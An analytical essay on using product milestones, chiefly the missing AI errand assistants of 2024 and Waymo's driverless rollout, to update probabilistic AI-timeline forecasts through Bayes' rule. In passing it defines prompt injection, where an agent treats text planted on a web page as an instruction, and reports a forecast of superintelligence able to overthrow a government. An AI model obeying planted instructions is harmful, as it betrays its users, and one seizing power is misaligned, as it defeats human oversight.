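# How AI product milestones should revise forecasts of AI timelines

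## What a product milestone can tell a forecaster

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level of capability. In conversation people usually give only the median, but the spread matters as much, because two forecasters who both say "ten years" can give very different odds for next year. The level most often discussed is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, and the choice of definition can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment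 as well as capability, was 2116 in the same survey.

Careful people disagree widely about timelines even when they use the same definition. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written dialogue by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI gave 40.

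A product milestone is an observable event in the use of AI. It can be a launch, a product that works reliably, or a level of adoption or revenue. Milestones are public and dated, which makes them appealing evidence in arguments about AI timelines. But it takes several inferences to get from a milestone to the question in dispute, and most of the difficulty is in making those inferences.

### From capability to revenue and back

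In the simplest account, AI progress pays for itself. Researchers train a model with some new capability, and a company turns it into a product that works. People and firms adopt the product and pay for it. The revenue attracts investment, which buys the computing power and staff for a more capable model. Any of these steps can take longer than expected or fail.

An AI system can be capable but still too unreliable to make a working product. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a discussion from September 2021, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations as "economically almost worthless". Cotra saw the same problem with language models. She said in 2023 that the year had finally brought the products she had "naively" pictured for 2021, and she blamed the delay on the amount of detail involved in making anything work. Computing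 power can also be a bottleneck. Open Philanthropy points out that AI can readily automate a share of the economy's tasks only if there is enough computing power to run a copy for every worker it would replace. A launch date also partly reflects a company's decision about when to release what it has.

Adoption depends on law and habit. Yudkowsky's favourite example was vaccines, which take a day to design but years to approve for sale. Cotra replied that many uses need no permission. Google already used machine learning to divide work among its chips, and she expected software, chip design and logistics to adopt better AI just as quietly.

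A product's revenue can greatly understate its usefulness. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky noted that if several firms sell equivalent coding tools, competition may keep their earnings far below the value the tools create. Revenue is tied even more loosely to investment, because investors pay for profits they expect later, so investment can rise before there is any revenue or fall while revenue is growing.

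Finally, investment increases capability only while there is something to buy. Habryka's summary of the 2023 dialogue describes an existing stock of chips that laboratories could buy, after which further growth would require the whole semiconductor industry to speed up. Money can also go to the wrong place. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Wright brothers, who were nowhere near the centre of spending on transport.

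A laboratory can use its newest model to help build the next one without launching it or having any customers. How much progress comes from this internal use is perhaps the biggest disagreement behind the cases in this report, because a laboratory that relies on it could advance a long way while its products looked ordinary.

Large revenue from a product is good evidence that it works and that people have adopted it. If revenue is missing, any link in the chain could have broken, and the revenue figure alone does not show which one.

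### Measures of capability that bypass the market

Forecasters therefore also want to measure capability directly. One common measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and finding the task length at which the model's success falls to the chosen rate. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it can replace a person for two hours of an ordinary working day. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports this with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where messy real tasks give much shorter horizons than the benchmark does.

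Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Forecasters can use it to compare rates of progress across years in which any one test would have gone from too hard to too easy. But an ECI score doesn't directly show what work a model can do, so a forecaster who uses it needs a separate argument about what happens at a given score.

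The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will reach Automated Coder, its name for AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group concedes that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to this, or whether any finite one does. Impressions of products can influence forecasters' estimates of that horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change and a faster measured trend helped bring his median forecast forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. So a forecast that looks like pure trend extrapolation can include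 a judgement about what a released model is like to use.

### Three views of what comes first

People on the products-first side hold that widely useful products must appear well before very powerful AI. They argue that if a system is extremely valuable, a somewhat weaker version is already worth a lot, and somebody will have built and sold it first. They therefore treat a missing product as evidence against short timelines, and a booming market as a stage the world must pass through before very powerful AI arrives.

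On the research-first view, AI may automate AI research before it is widely useful anywhere else. Kokotajlo argued roughly this in 2023. He agreed with Cotra that commercial applications had come more slowly than expected, but attributed much of the delay to the difficulty of shipping products to general consumers. Uses inside a laboratory could come faster because the users are experts, sit next to the developers, and can tolerate a tool that fails often. A forecaster who holds this view will look at what the laboratory's own staff are doing with the model rather than at consumer products.

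The slow-diffusion view holds that AI's effects will take decades because diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through people, firms and working practices, sets their pace (a later section gives the argument in full). Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk now expect AGI very soon but expect AI to take a very long time to transform the real world. Someone with both beliefs need not revise their economic forecast after a spectacular launch, or their AGI forecast after dismal adoption figures.

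### Christiano and Yudkowsky on revenue

The first two views were shaped largely by an argument about "takeoff", the transition from AI that is merely useful to AI that far surpasses people. Paul Christiano, who had led work on alignment at OpenAI, argued in a 2018 essay that takeoff would be slow, in the sense that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section, and then the two argued about it in a chat for a couple of hours.

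Christiano's argument was commercial. By the time AI was changing the world in strange ways, he expected trillions of dollars of spending on AI research and development, mostly in hope of future profit, and revenues "probably in the trillions" as well. Google alone was about 1% of the US economy, and he imagined Google and its peers reaching 10 to 20%. For Codex, the coding model that OpenAI had just released, he guessed that income would climb quickly to some starting point under $10 million a year and then double annually. He argued that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere, which they don't.

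Yudkowsky called trillions in revenue before the end "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, for two reasons. First, small changes in design can have enormous effects. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact, and a nuclear pile behaves very differently just above the critical point than just below it. Second, regulators and institutions block most improvements, so even a very able AI would earn little until it could get around them. He expected world output to stay on trend until an abrupt end.

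The second reason makes the dispute very hard to test, as Christiano noticed at the time. If bottlenecks keep powerful AI from earning money, modest revenue is consistent with weak AI and also with dangerous AI that nobody is allowed to use for much. Revenue would distinguish Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's only if it were very high. Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions in lightly regulated areas, and could imagine AI companions as "a hundred-billion-dollar industry" within ten years. Christiano thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by redirecting existing spending on technology. Annual revenue in the hundreds of billions is therefore fairly consistent with both views. Trillions would not be, and neither would a year of 10% world economic growth that was clearly due to AI, which Yudkowsky agreed would sound much more like Christiano's story. A comment on *a slow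 takeoff might still look fast* sets the threshold higher, at tens of trillions in revenue, which would make a slow takeoff very likely. With tens or hundreds of billions, the commenter thought the question would depend on how investors value AI.

Growth is an awkward measure in any case. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues against using GDP this way, or at least against doing so without caveats. Cotra's definition also sets aside the question of whether people would adopt the software, and Yudkowsky thought adoption would be the bottleneck.

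Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views moved closer when Cotra pressed them on where AI would be used. Yudkowsky granted that if the whole cycle of chip manufacturing used far more AI effort, with no bottlenecks outside AI, this would matter much more to a takeoff than he usually supposed. Christiano thought AI would mostly be used to improve hardware and software. He also described an extreme case, close to what people now mean by research-first, in which AI takes over its own development and doubles its output in six months and then in three, without having affected the physical economy beforehand. He found this unlikely "but at least coherent".

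Five years later Christiano sounded much more alarmed. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees a 1 in 3 chance, absent any slowing down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), published the same month, he expects much faster gains within a year or two because AI is starting to automate AI research. His argument now doesn't depend on AI first earning trillions in revenue. A forecaster can think that big markets usually come first and still give a lot of weight to the case where they don't.

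### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In odds form, for a hypothesis H and an observation E, it reads:

posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, or odds of 1 to 4. An observation that is three times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't would raise the odds to 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%.

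The hard part is the likelihood ratio, which can't be looked up and has to come from a causal model, an account of what produces AI progress and in what order its effects appear. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a company launches an assistant that reliably runs errands on a computer. A products-first forecaster might say that such a launch had a 90% chance of happening by now if AGI is within three years, and 30% otherwise. A research-first forecaster, who thinks laboratories on the brink of AGI may not bother with errands, might say 50% and 40%. If both gave AGI within three years a 20% chance before the launch, the first should now give it 43% and the second 24%. The difference comes entirely from their causal models.

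Now suppose the launch does not happen. The likelihood ratio then uses the probabilities of no launch. For the products-first forecaster these are 10% and 70%, so the forecast drops from 20% to about 3%. For the research-first forecaster they are 50% and 60%, so it drops to 17%. The absence of a launch is evidence only to the extent that the forecaster expected a launch more strongly in one kind of world than in the other. When a product is missing, as with the missing assistants of 2024, it is useful to ask people what they had predicted. If a launch supports short timelines, its absence must count against them. The products-first forecaster had a 42% chance of moving up to 43% and a 58% chance of moving down to 3%, and these must average out to the original 20%.

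A product milestone can't greatly raise or lower confidence in a forecaster who allows for nearly every outcome. Yudkowsky said that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two. Christiano put more probability on a smooth path, so smooth progress would favour his account, but only modestly, because Yudkowsky had never ruled it out.

A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of several milestones only if, given the hypothesis, each would be as surprising after the earlier ones as it would be alone. A better coding model can produce a celebrated launch, a jump in users, higher revenue and a new funding round within months. After the first of these, the others are largely expected, so counting them all at full strength amounts to counting the same fact four times. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of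 Automated Coder from time horizons, from coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) and from revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues called "a somewhat encouraging sign". Their caution seems right, because all three measures rise when the same few companies train a better coding model.

The same group provided an example of a large update that November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance. To revise a forecast after such a surprise, a forecaster also needs to know which alternatives made the observation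 more likely. The group found these by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the METR figure. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers, was February 2027. The date moved later when the futures also had to match a slower reading for May 2026. Filtering can only select among futures that the model can generate, which is a weakness when the surprise suggests that the model is wrong (a later section covers fitting and testing).

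All the forecasters in the group came to think such a researcher was likely during 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the same evidence, puts the chance slightly below 50%. It also complains that anyone who believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace should have learned little from METR. This is the common-cause problem again, because the companies' public statements and the outside report describe the same underlying fact.

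### Updating range by range

Most evidence about products bears on the near future and hardly at all on the distant future, so it works better to split the forecast into date ranges than to update a single median. The forecaster multiplies the chance of each range by the probability of the observation if AGI arrives in that range, then rescales the chances so that they add up to 100%. The example below uses an invented forecaster who had half expected to see a reliable assistant on the market and sees none.

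| AGI arrives in | Chance before | Probability of no assistant yet, if so | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 10% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 3 to 10 years | 40% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 43% |
| Over 10 years | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 53% |

The near-term chance falls by more than half, while the long-term chance barely changes. The third column shows why. A missing assistant today is unsurprising whether AGI is eight or thirty years away, so its absence doesn't help distinguish between those two timelines. The median moves from ten years to just over ten.

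Someone who starts at 50%, 30% and 20% and applies the same likelihoods ends up at 27%, 44% and 29%. Their median moves from three years to between six and seven, if the probability is spread evenly within the middle range. So two people can agree entirely on how to interpret the missing assistant and still revise their forecasts by very different amounts.

Real forecasts differ in this way. In the August 2026 update, which assumes companies go as fast as is technically feasible, Kokotajlo's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for Automated Coder were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Eli Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Their 10th percentiles are only five months apart, but their 90th percentiles are about forty years apart. Kokotajlo put more than half of his probability within three years and under a tenth of it beyond ten, so a disappointing year of products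 would count against far more of his probability than of Lifland's.

Some evidence should change the probability a forecaster gives to the far range. In 2023 Erdil gave even odds that, looking back in thirty years, he would find that a model based on computing power had captured most of what mattered. If it had not, he saw no other clear path to AGI, and his timeline became much longer. For him, a sign that more computing power had stopped producing better models would shift probability from both nearer ranges to the last one. A late or clumsy product is seldom such a sign, and a forecaster who treats it as one has to explain why the approach is at fault rather than the packaging, the price or the law.

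## The personal assistants missing at the end of 2024

Ajeya Cotra expected that by about the end of 2024 she would be using an AI agent, software that takes a series of actions by itself to complete a task, to book flights and restaurants and shop for simple goods. No agent she could buy did this well enough for her to bother using it. Her disappointment is better evidence than most because a year earlier she, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil had written down how much such a product would change their minds.

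### What an assistant would have changed

To find out why their medians for automating remote jobs ran from his own 4 years through Cotra's 13 to Erdil's 40, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in six dated stages, ending in superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026, and asked everyone how likely AGI by 2027 would look to them at each stage. He later stressed that he had written it as a thought experiment and that his median at the time was 2027. Habryka and colleagues record these answers:

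| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that reads screens and outputs keystrokes and clicks | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Third quarter of 2024: a general assistant built on it, which many people rave about | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
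| 4. Third quarter of 2025: millions trust the assistant with passwords and errands, and laboratory researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at the company that made it | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Third quarter of 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three start far apart but react similarly to the assistant. The launch at stage 2 multiplies Cotra's odds by 1.5, Kokotajlo's by 1.9 and Erdil's by 2.1. The mature assistant at stage 4 multiplies them by 3, 3.9 and 2.4. So in 2023 even Kokotajlo, who was most sympathetic to the research-first view, thought that a popular assistant in 2024 would be moderate evidence for short timelines.

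He should therefore have lowered his probability if the assistant failed to appear, by an amount that depends on how likely he had thought the launch was. If he gave the stage 2 launch a 40% chance, its absence should have taken him from 50% to 40%. If he gave it a 20% chance, he should have dropped only to about 46%. He did not record the chance he gave the launch, so nobody can check whether he revised his forecast enough.

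Erdil's forecast leapt at stage 5 because Kokotajlo had described the AI as "basically doing all the work by itself", which Erdil took to include running the laboratory. He could hardly imagine that without AGI. When Cotra queried this, he said that if the AI had automated only the research and not the company's other tasks, he might raise his forecast slightly or not at all. This disagreement is much deeper than the one about assistants. Kokotajlo thought automated research would lead to AGI almost at once, while Erdil thought it might show only that AI had become very good at research.

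### Late products and weak systems

Kokotajlo had said he couldn't see a ten-year gap, or a ten-thousandfold gap in training computation, between GPT-4 and a system that worked like a remote OpenAI engineer thinking at ten times human speed. Cotra replied that such a gap seemed roughly right to her. She was correcting for her own enthusiasm, because since 2020 she had consistently been wrong about how well "impressive capabilities in the lab" would translate into high economic value.

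Kokotajlo thought she had drawn the wrong lesson from her mistakes. He argued that products need time and a lot of what the participants called schlep, the tedious work of fixing faults and finding out what customers want, so a product can arrive late even when the underlying system is capable. He said that if AI progress stopped that day and people only kept building applications with the existing models, AI would still be producing orders of magnitude more economic value in 2030. Another participant doubted that it would reach a hundredfold, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had more or less made the figure up. The same participant argued that going from $1 billion a year to $100 billion is easier than going from $100 billion to $10 trillion, and that doubling the speed of AI research looked more like the second step. Kokotajlo disagreed because he thought AI research still had many easy improvements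 left to make and would therefore be easy to speed up.

The experience of expert users can distinguish the two explanations, at least roughly. If the models can't do the work, a laboratory's own engineers should find them nearly as disappointing as the public does. If the trouble is schlep, engineers should get value out of them long before anyone else, as Kokotajlo expected. He also expected AI to take over much of the schlep around the time it became good enough to work as a remote engineer, which would shorten the delay when it mattered most.

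Kokotajlo conceded that he had been too optimistic about companies. He had wrongly assumed that at least one laboratory would pursue the fastest way to AGI "with gusto". But he and the others disagreed about how to correct for this error. Erdil thought Kokotajlo's forecast left very little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo wanted to allow for it by adding about three years, while he thought the others wanted to multiply the whole wait by some factor.

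The choice matters a lot when a forecaster tries to learn from a late product. The products that Cotra had pictured for 2021 arrived in 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that she had formed that picture in 2020, so the products took three years instead of one. If a forecaster responded by adding two years to a four-year forecast for AGI, it would become six years. If the forecaster multiplied it by three, it would become twelve.

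Kokotajlo defended adding by arguing that people underestimate delays when they forecast by imagining a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend. Nobody halves the slope of a steady improvement in computer chips to allow for human optimism. He thought the very short scenarios were built from imagined steps, so he stretched only those. He could easily see AGI arriving in 2025, and doubling the wait gave him 2027. But extending a trend in benchmark scores only predicts when a system will reach a given score. The forecaster still has to imagine the steps from that score to a system that does the job. The missing products were evidence about those steps, so I don't think extrapolation exempts him from accounting for them.

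### Fast benchmarks and no assistant

Around the turn of 2025, Cotra revisited the dialogue in its comments. At about the time it took place, she had launched a programme to fund agent benchmarks made of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected agents to exhaust these benchmarks in two to three years and to be about halfway there by the end of 2024, doing moderately difficult half-hour tasks as reliably as experts and struggling with anything over an hour. Progress was almost twice as fast as she had guessed. Agents seemed able to do self-contained programming tasks that take experts several hours, and the benchmarks looked likely to last only 1 to 1.5 years.

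One commenter disputed the "several hours" figure. In a recent government evaluation using CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, models had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that takes people more than 40 minutes, although the evaluators had not tested OpenAI's newest model, o3. Another commenter replied that CyBench takes its times from the fastest of the top competition teams, and that an ordinary professional would need much longer. The figure depends heavily on whose times the benchmark uses, but nobody in the exchange denied that agents had improved quickly.

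In the comments under Habryka and colleagues, Cotra wrote that she had once again overestimated how useful AI would be to people who aren't programmers. She had expected a usable assistant for errands at about the time agents could handle half-hour coding tasks, and before they could handle tasks of an hour or more. Instead, agents could handle the longer coding tasks while there was still no usable assistant.

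Her timeline still got shorter. She put it close to that of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who had placed his at the geometric mean of her 2023 timeline and Kokotajlo's. Those had medians of 13 and 4 years, which gives about seven years. Erdil also shortened his timeline, from 40 years to 30, mainly because of revenue. Kokotajlo kept his at 2027.

Cotra made two remarks about the missing assistant that are hard to reconcile. She said it didn't affect her timelines much. She also said that if she had seen both the fast benchmark progress and the assistants she was expecting, her timelines would now match Kokotajlo's, which would have brought her median forward by several years. But if she "definitely expected" the assistants, their absence should have changed her timelines much more than their arrival would have. The remarks may be consistent if the benchmark progress made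 a working assistant more informative. Once agents were scoring so well, it would have shown that the scores carried over into ordinary life, which was what she was least sure about. She also admitted that she was largely deferring to friends who used agents every day and didn't think the missing assistant was a big deal. That may be sensible, but the friends were mostly programmers, the one group for whom agents already worked.

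### What the missing assistant was worth

Cotra told Kokotajlo that the disagreement was about causal models. In her view, how much the missing assistants should count depended on whether someone had thought superintelligence by 2027 required personal assistants in 2024. She said many people strongly believed it did, Kokotajlo hardly believed it at all, and she was somewhere in the middle.

Her three positions can be illustrated with numbers. A forecaster might start by giving the short timeline a 20% chance, and think there is a 70% chance of seeing no assistant by the end of 2024 if timelines are longer.

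| Does the short timeline require an assistant by 2024? | Chance of no assistant if the timeline is short | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after no assistant | Forecast if one had arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 0.10 | 0.14 | 3% | 43% |
| Probably | 0.35 | 0.50 | 11% | 35% |
| Hardly | 0.65 | 0.93 | 19% | 23% |

For the middle row, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 for the short timeline and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the longer ones, and 0.07 out of 0.63 is about 11%. Depending on the row, one missing product can cut the forecast to a sixth of what it was or barely change it. The last column is a useful check on honesty, because a forecaster who barely lowers the forecast when the assistant is missing has to raise it only slightly if one arrives. Anyone who would have taken an assistant in 2024 as a strong sign that AGI was near therefore can't choose the bottom row after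 none appeared.

The 0.7 needs as much scrutiny as the other numbers. It is based on the idea that an assistant might well have appeared even if AGI were decades off, since booking a flight isn't very hard. Someone more confident of this might use 0.5. The bottom row would then rise from 20% to about 25%, because a missing assistant would be more likely in the short-timeline world than in the other. Cotra described a mechanism for this counterintuitive result in April 2025. She worried that companies would use their models mainly to speed up AI and hardware research, earn just enough to keep going, and not bother with a great assistant, which is hard to build now and would be much easier after an explosion in capabilities.

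Kokotajlo replied that his record was consistent. The 2026 entry in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, includes the line "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." So even then he expected widespread, useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. He said he had no general theory about the order in which technologies arrive. He expected so short a gap because a company that has had a popular, working assistant for two years should be able to work out how to make a better version that dramatically speeds up its own research.

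This reason limits how long the world can have good assistants without superintelligence. It doesn't establish that the assistants must come first, so their absence in 2024 was only weak evidence against his forecast. A popular assistant that has worked for two years or more at a company whose research has not sped up much would be stronger evidence against it.

His view also implies that a missing assistant counts more against short timelines as time passes. Someone who expected superintelligence in late 2027 and assistants a year or two earlier had no reason to expect an assistant by the end of 2024, but did by the middle of 2026. Suppose that by then the chance of still having no good assistant was 0.3 on the short timeline and 0.5 on the longer ones. A 20% forecast for the short timeline would fall to 13%, whereas the lack of an assistant at the end of 2024 had lowered it only to 19%.

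### Narayanan's speed limit

Kokotajlo attributes the missing assistant mostly to priorities and unfinished work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the cause will be much harder to remove. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan published in April 2025, discusses his claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An agent that books travel has to encounter real failures before it can learn from them, which takes time, and people are reluctant to test it while it still has bugs. Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers always having to write special rules for them, but that much of this learning will have to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks.

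Narayanan adds that some mistakes are more serious than others. He found the "deep research" tools, which search the web and write a report, more useful than a web agent for shopping. Both take many steps, but a bad paragraph wastes a minute of the reader's time, while a wrong purchase costs money. An agent can therefore be capable enough to impress people in a demonstration but too unreliable to trust with a credit card. He calls this the capability-reliability gap.

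If an errand takes 20 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes only 36% of its errands. At 99% per step it finishes 82%, and it needs 99.9% to finish 98%. If each tenfold cut in the error rate takes another round of data from real customers, the assistant could be years away even though every step looks nearly solved.

Cotra suspects that this picture is misleading, because most of the unreliability may come from one or two missing skills, such as noticing and correcting one's own errors or learning from only a few examples. In the example above, an agent that still slipped on 5% of steps but caught and repaired nine in ten of those slips would finish about 90% of its errands. On her account, reliability could arrive quite suddenly. Kokotajlo made a similar point in 2023, when he said that the way forward was to recover from errors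 rather than avoid every one. Narayanan accepted that the gap might close quickly, but he thought it would most likely take a long time, and he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would close it.

He would change his mind if a fairly general assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights out of the box and that he would want to use. When Cotra asked about such an assistant, he said, "That would definitely be a big shift." As he remembers it, everyone expected these agents within a week of GPT-4's release because they thought capability was the only obstacle. They then ran into unreliability, cost, trouble with context, and prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted on a web page for an instruction. If developers overcame all of these barriers within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

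He would also accept evidence well short of a product. If a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but far too slow and expensive to sell, he would find it "super convincing", since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He would also be convinced by a real-world skill that a company had developed almost entirely in the laboratory. Such a skill would test his argument more directly than a finished assistant, which could have learned its skills from millions of customers, as he predicts.

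Erdil had asked for much the same thing in 2023. He said he would probably move substantially towards Cotra's view if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. Both sceptics want to see transfer, the ability to apply a skill to unfamiliar tasks. Cotra pointed out that outsiders find transfer very hard to measure because they don't know what a company has already put in the training data.

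### Consumer agents in 2025 and 2026

Companies did start selling agents to the public. OpenAI released Operator, which operates a web browser for the user, in January 2025 and built an agent into ChatGPT that July. But a launch shows only that a company was willing to release a product. Three months after Operator's release, Narayanan compared shopping agents unfavourably with research tools and still described a useful general assistant as hypothetical.

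In the first half of 2026, Kokotajlo revisited his six stages in the comments under Habryka and colleagues' piece. He judged that the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months late. In that stage, millions of people treat the assistant as a co-worker and let it handle shopping and personal administration. His exception was continual learning, the ability to keep picking up skills from use. He didn't think anyone had really achieved it, although companies were updating their models about once a month.

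Commenters were less generous. One agreed that the description fitted programmers, but not their own job or household tasks, for which they used AI a fair amount and mostly as a chatbot, though they said others' experience might differ. Kokotajlo had imagined new models gaining their abilities mainly by training on customers' tasks, and the commenter doubted that this was happening. If the commenter is right, that is also awkward for Narayanan, who expects much of the learning to come from deployment. Kokotajlo then conceded that AI was arguably at stage 3, though he thought stage 4 was closer.

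Another commenter found that the scenario looked good with every waiting time multiplied by 1.7. Stage 2 then matched the arrival of o3 as an agent in the second quarter of 2025, and stage 3 matched a jump in late 2025, when the commenter had become comfortable letting AI write code without checking all of it. With the same multiplier, the trusted assistant of stage 4 would arrive in the last quarter of 2026, and superintelligence in about the middle of 2028. Two matched dates are weak support for a scaling factor, especially one chosen to fit them. Both matches also rest on what agents could do for people who write software, so they provide very little evidence about booking flights or ordering groceries.

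If stage 4 had arrived, the 2023 answers would imply a 90% chance of AGI within a couple of years for Kokotajlo, 75% for Cotra and 30% for Erdil. A commenter observed that all three now seemed to be below those numbers, and Erdil agreed that he was. He could not remember how he had interpreted stage 4, but concluded that he must have pictured something more impressive than what had happened. The world of 2026 felt to him like the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in late 2023, but raising his probability of AGI from 6% to 30% would have required something beyond the 90th. He had warned in the original dialogue that the stages were too vague to judge afterwards, and he noted that this prediction, unlike many of his others, had come true.

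Erdil and Kokotajlo did find a sharper test over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to build most of them for him, leaving him to design the experiments and interpret the results. Erdil thought this would probably not happen within fifteen years. The result after four years would move one of them towards the other's view. This is a much better milestone than "a good assistant" because they disagreed about it beforehand, Kokotajlo will know whether it has happened, and the work involved could speed up AI research.

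The strict products-first forecaster did worst on this record. Anyone who cut the short timeline to 3% because nobody could buy an AI travel agent in 2024 would have been poorly prepared for the AI-driven acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic in late 2026. That acceleration is only an estimate, and it is not superintelligence, so the short timeline may still prove wrong. But research did speed up before AI could handle errands, which is the order Kokotajlo had argued for. A more flexible products-first forecaster can answer that a widely useful product did come first, and that its customers were programmers. Cotra had already said at the turn of 2025 that AI was roughly following the gradual path from slightly useful to very useful that people expect of a technology, but only "for programmers, not for a lot of other people".

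The delay supports the slow-diffusion view less than it might seem to, because for Cotra, at least, the problem in 2024 was that nothing was good enough to adopt. Narayanan's account does better, because it explains why programming came first. Code is easy to test and usually easy to undo, so errors do little harm and an agent can practise on a vast scale without any customers. The same is true of a good deal of AI research, however, so his speed limit may apply least in the field that Kokotajlo and Cotra worry about most. Narayanan granted something close to this when Cotra asked him to imagine AI systems inside the companies working at the level of team leaders and moving significant sums of money. He said that this would substantially change his views, whatever was happening to assistants outside.

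## Driverless cars and the gap between a demonstration and a service

Personal assistants are too new to show how long it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a product people can rely on, but driverless cars have a record of more than ten years. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google's driverless-car project became a separate company, Waymo, the following year. Waymo began offering rides to customers in Austin in March 2025 (dpa-AFX, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*, 2026), nearly nine and a half years after Mahan's trip.

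### What companies promised and what they delivered

The industry had promised to move much faster. In August 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals working in a ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. General Motors told investors in late 2017 that it would launch robotaxis in large cities in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

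None of this happened on time. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless subsidiary, in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024. Tesla now offers driverless rides in several cities, but even Waymo, the market leader, had only a little over 4,000 vehicles in September 2026.

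Waymo started slowly and then expanded quickly. According to EVMagz, it launched in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco only in 2024. By November 2025, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* described taking the human driver out of the car in a new city as "routine". The company served six metropolitan areas at the start of February 2026, ten by the end of that month and 15 by October.

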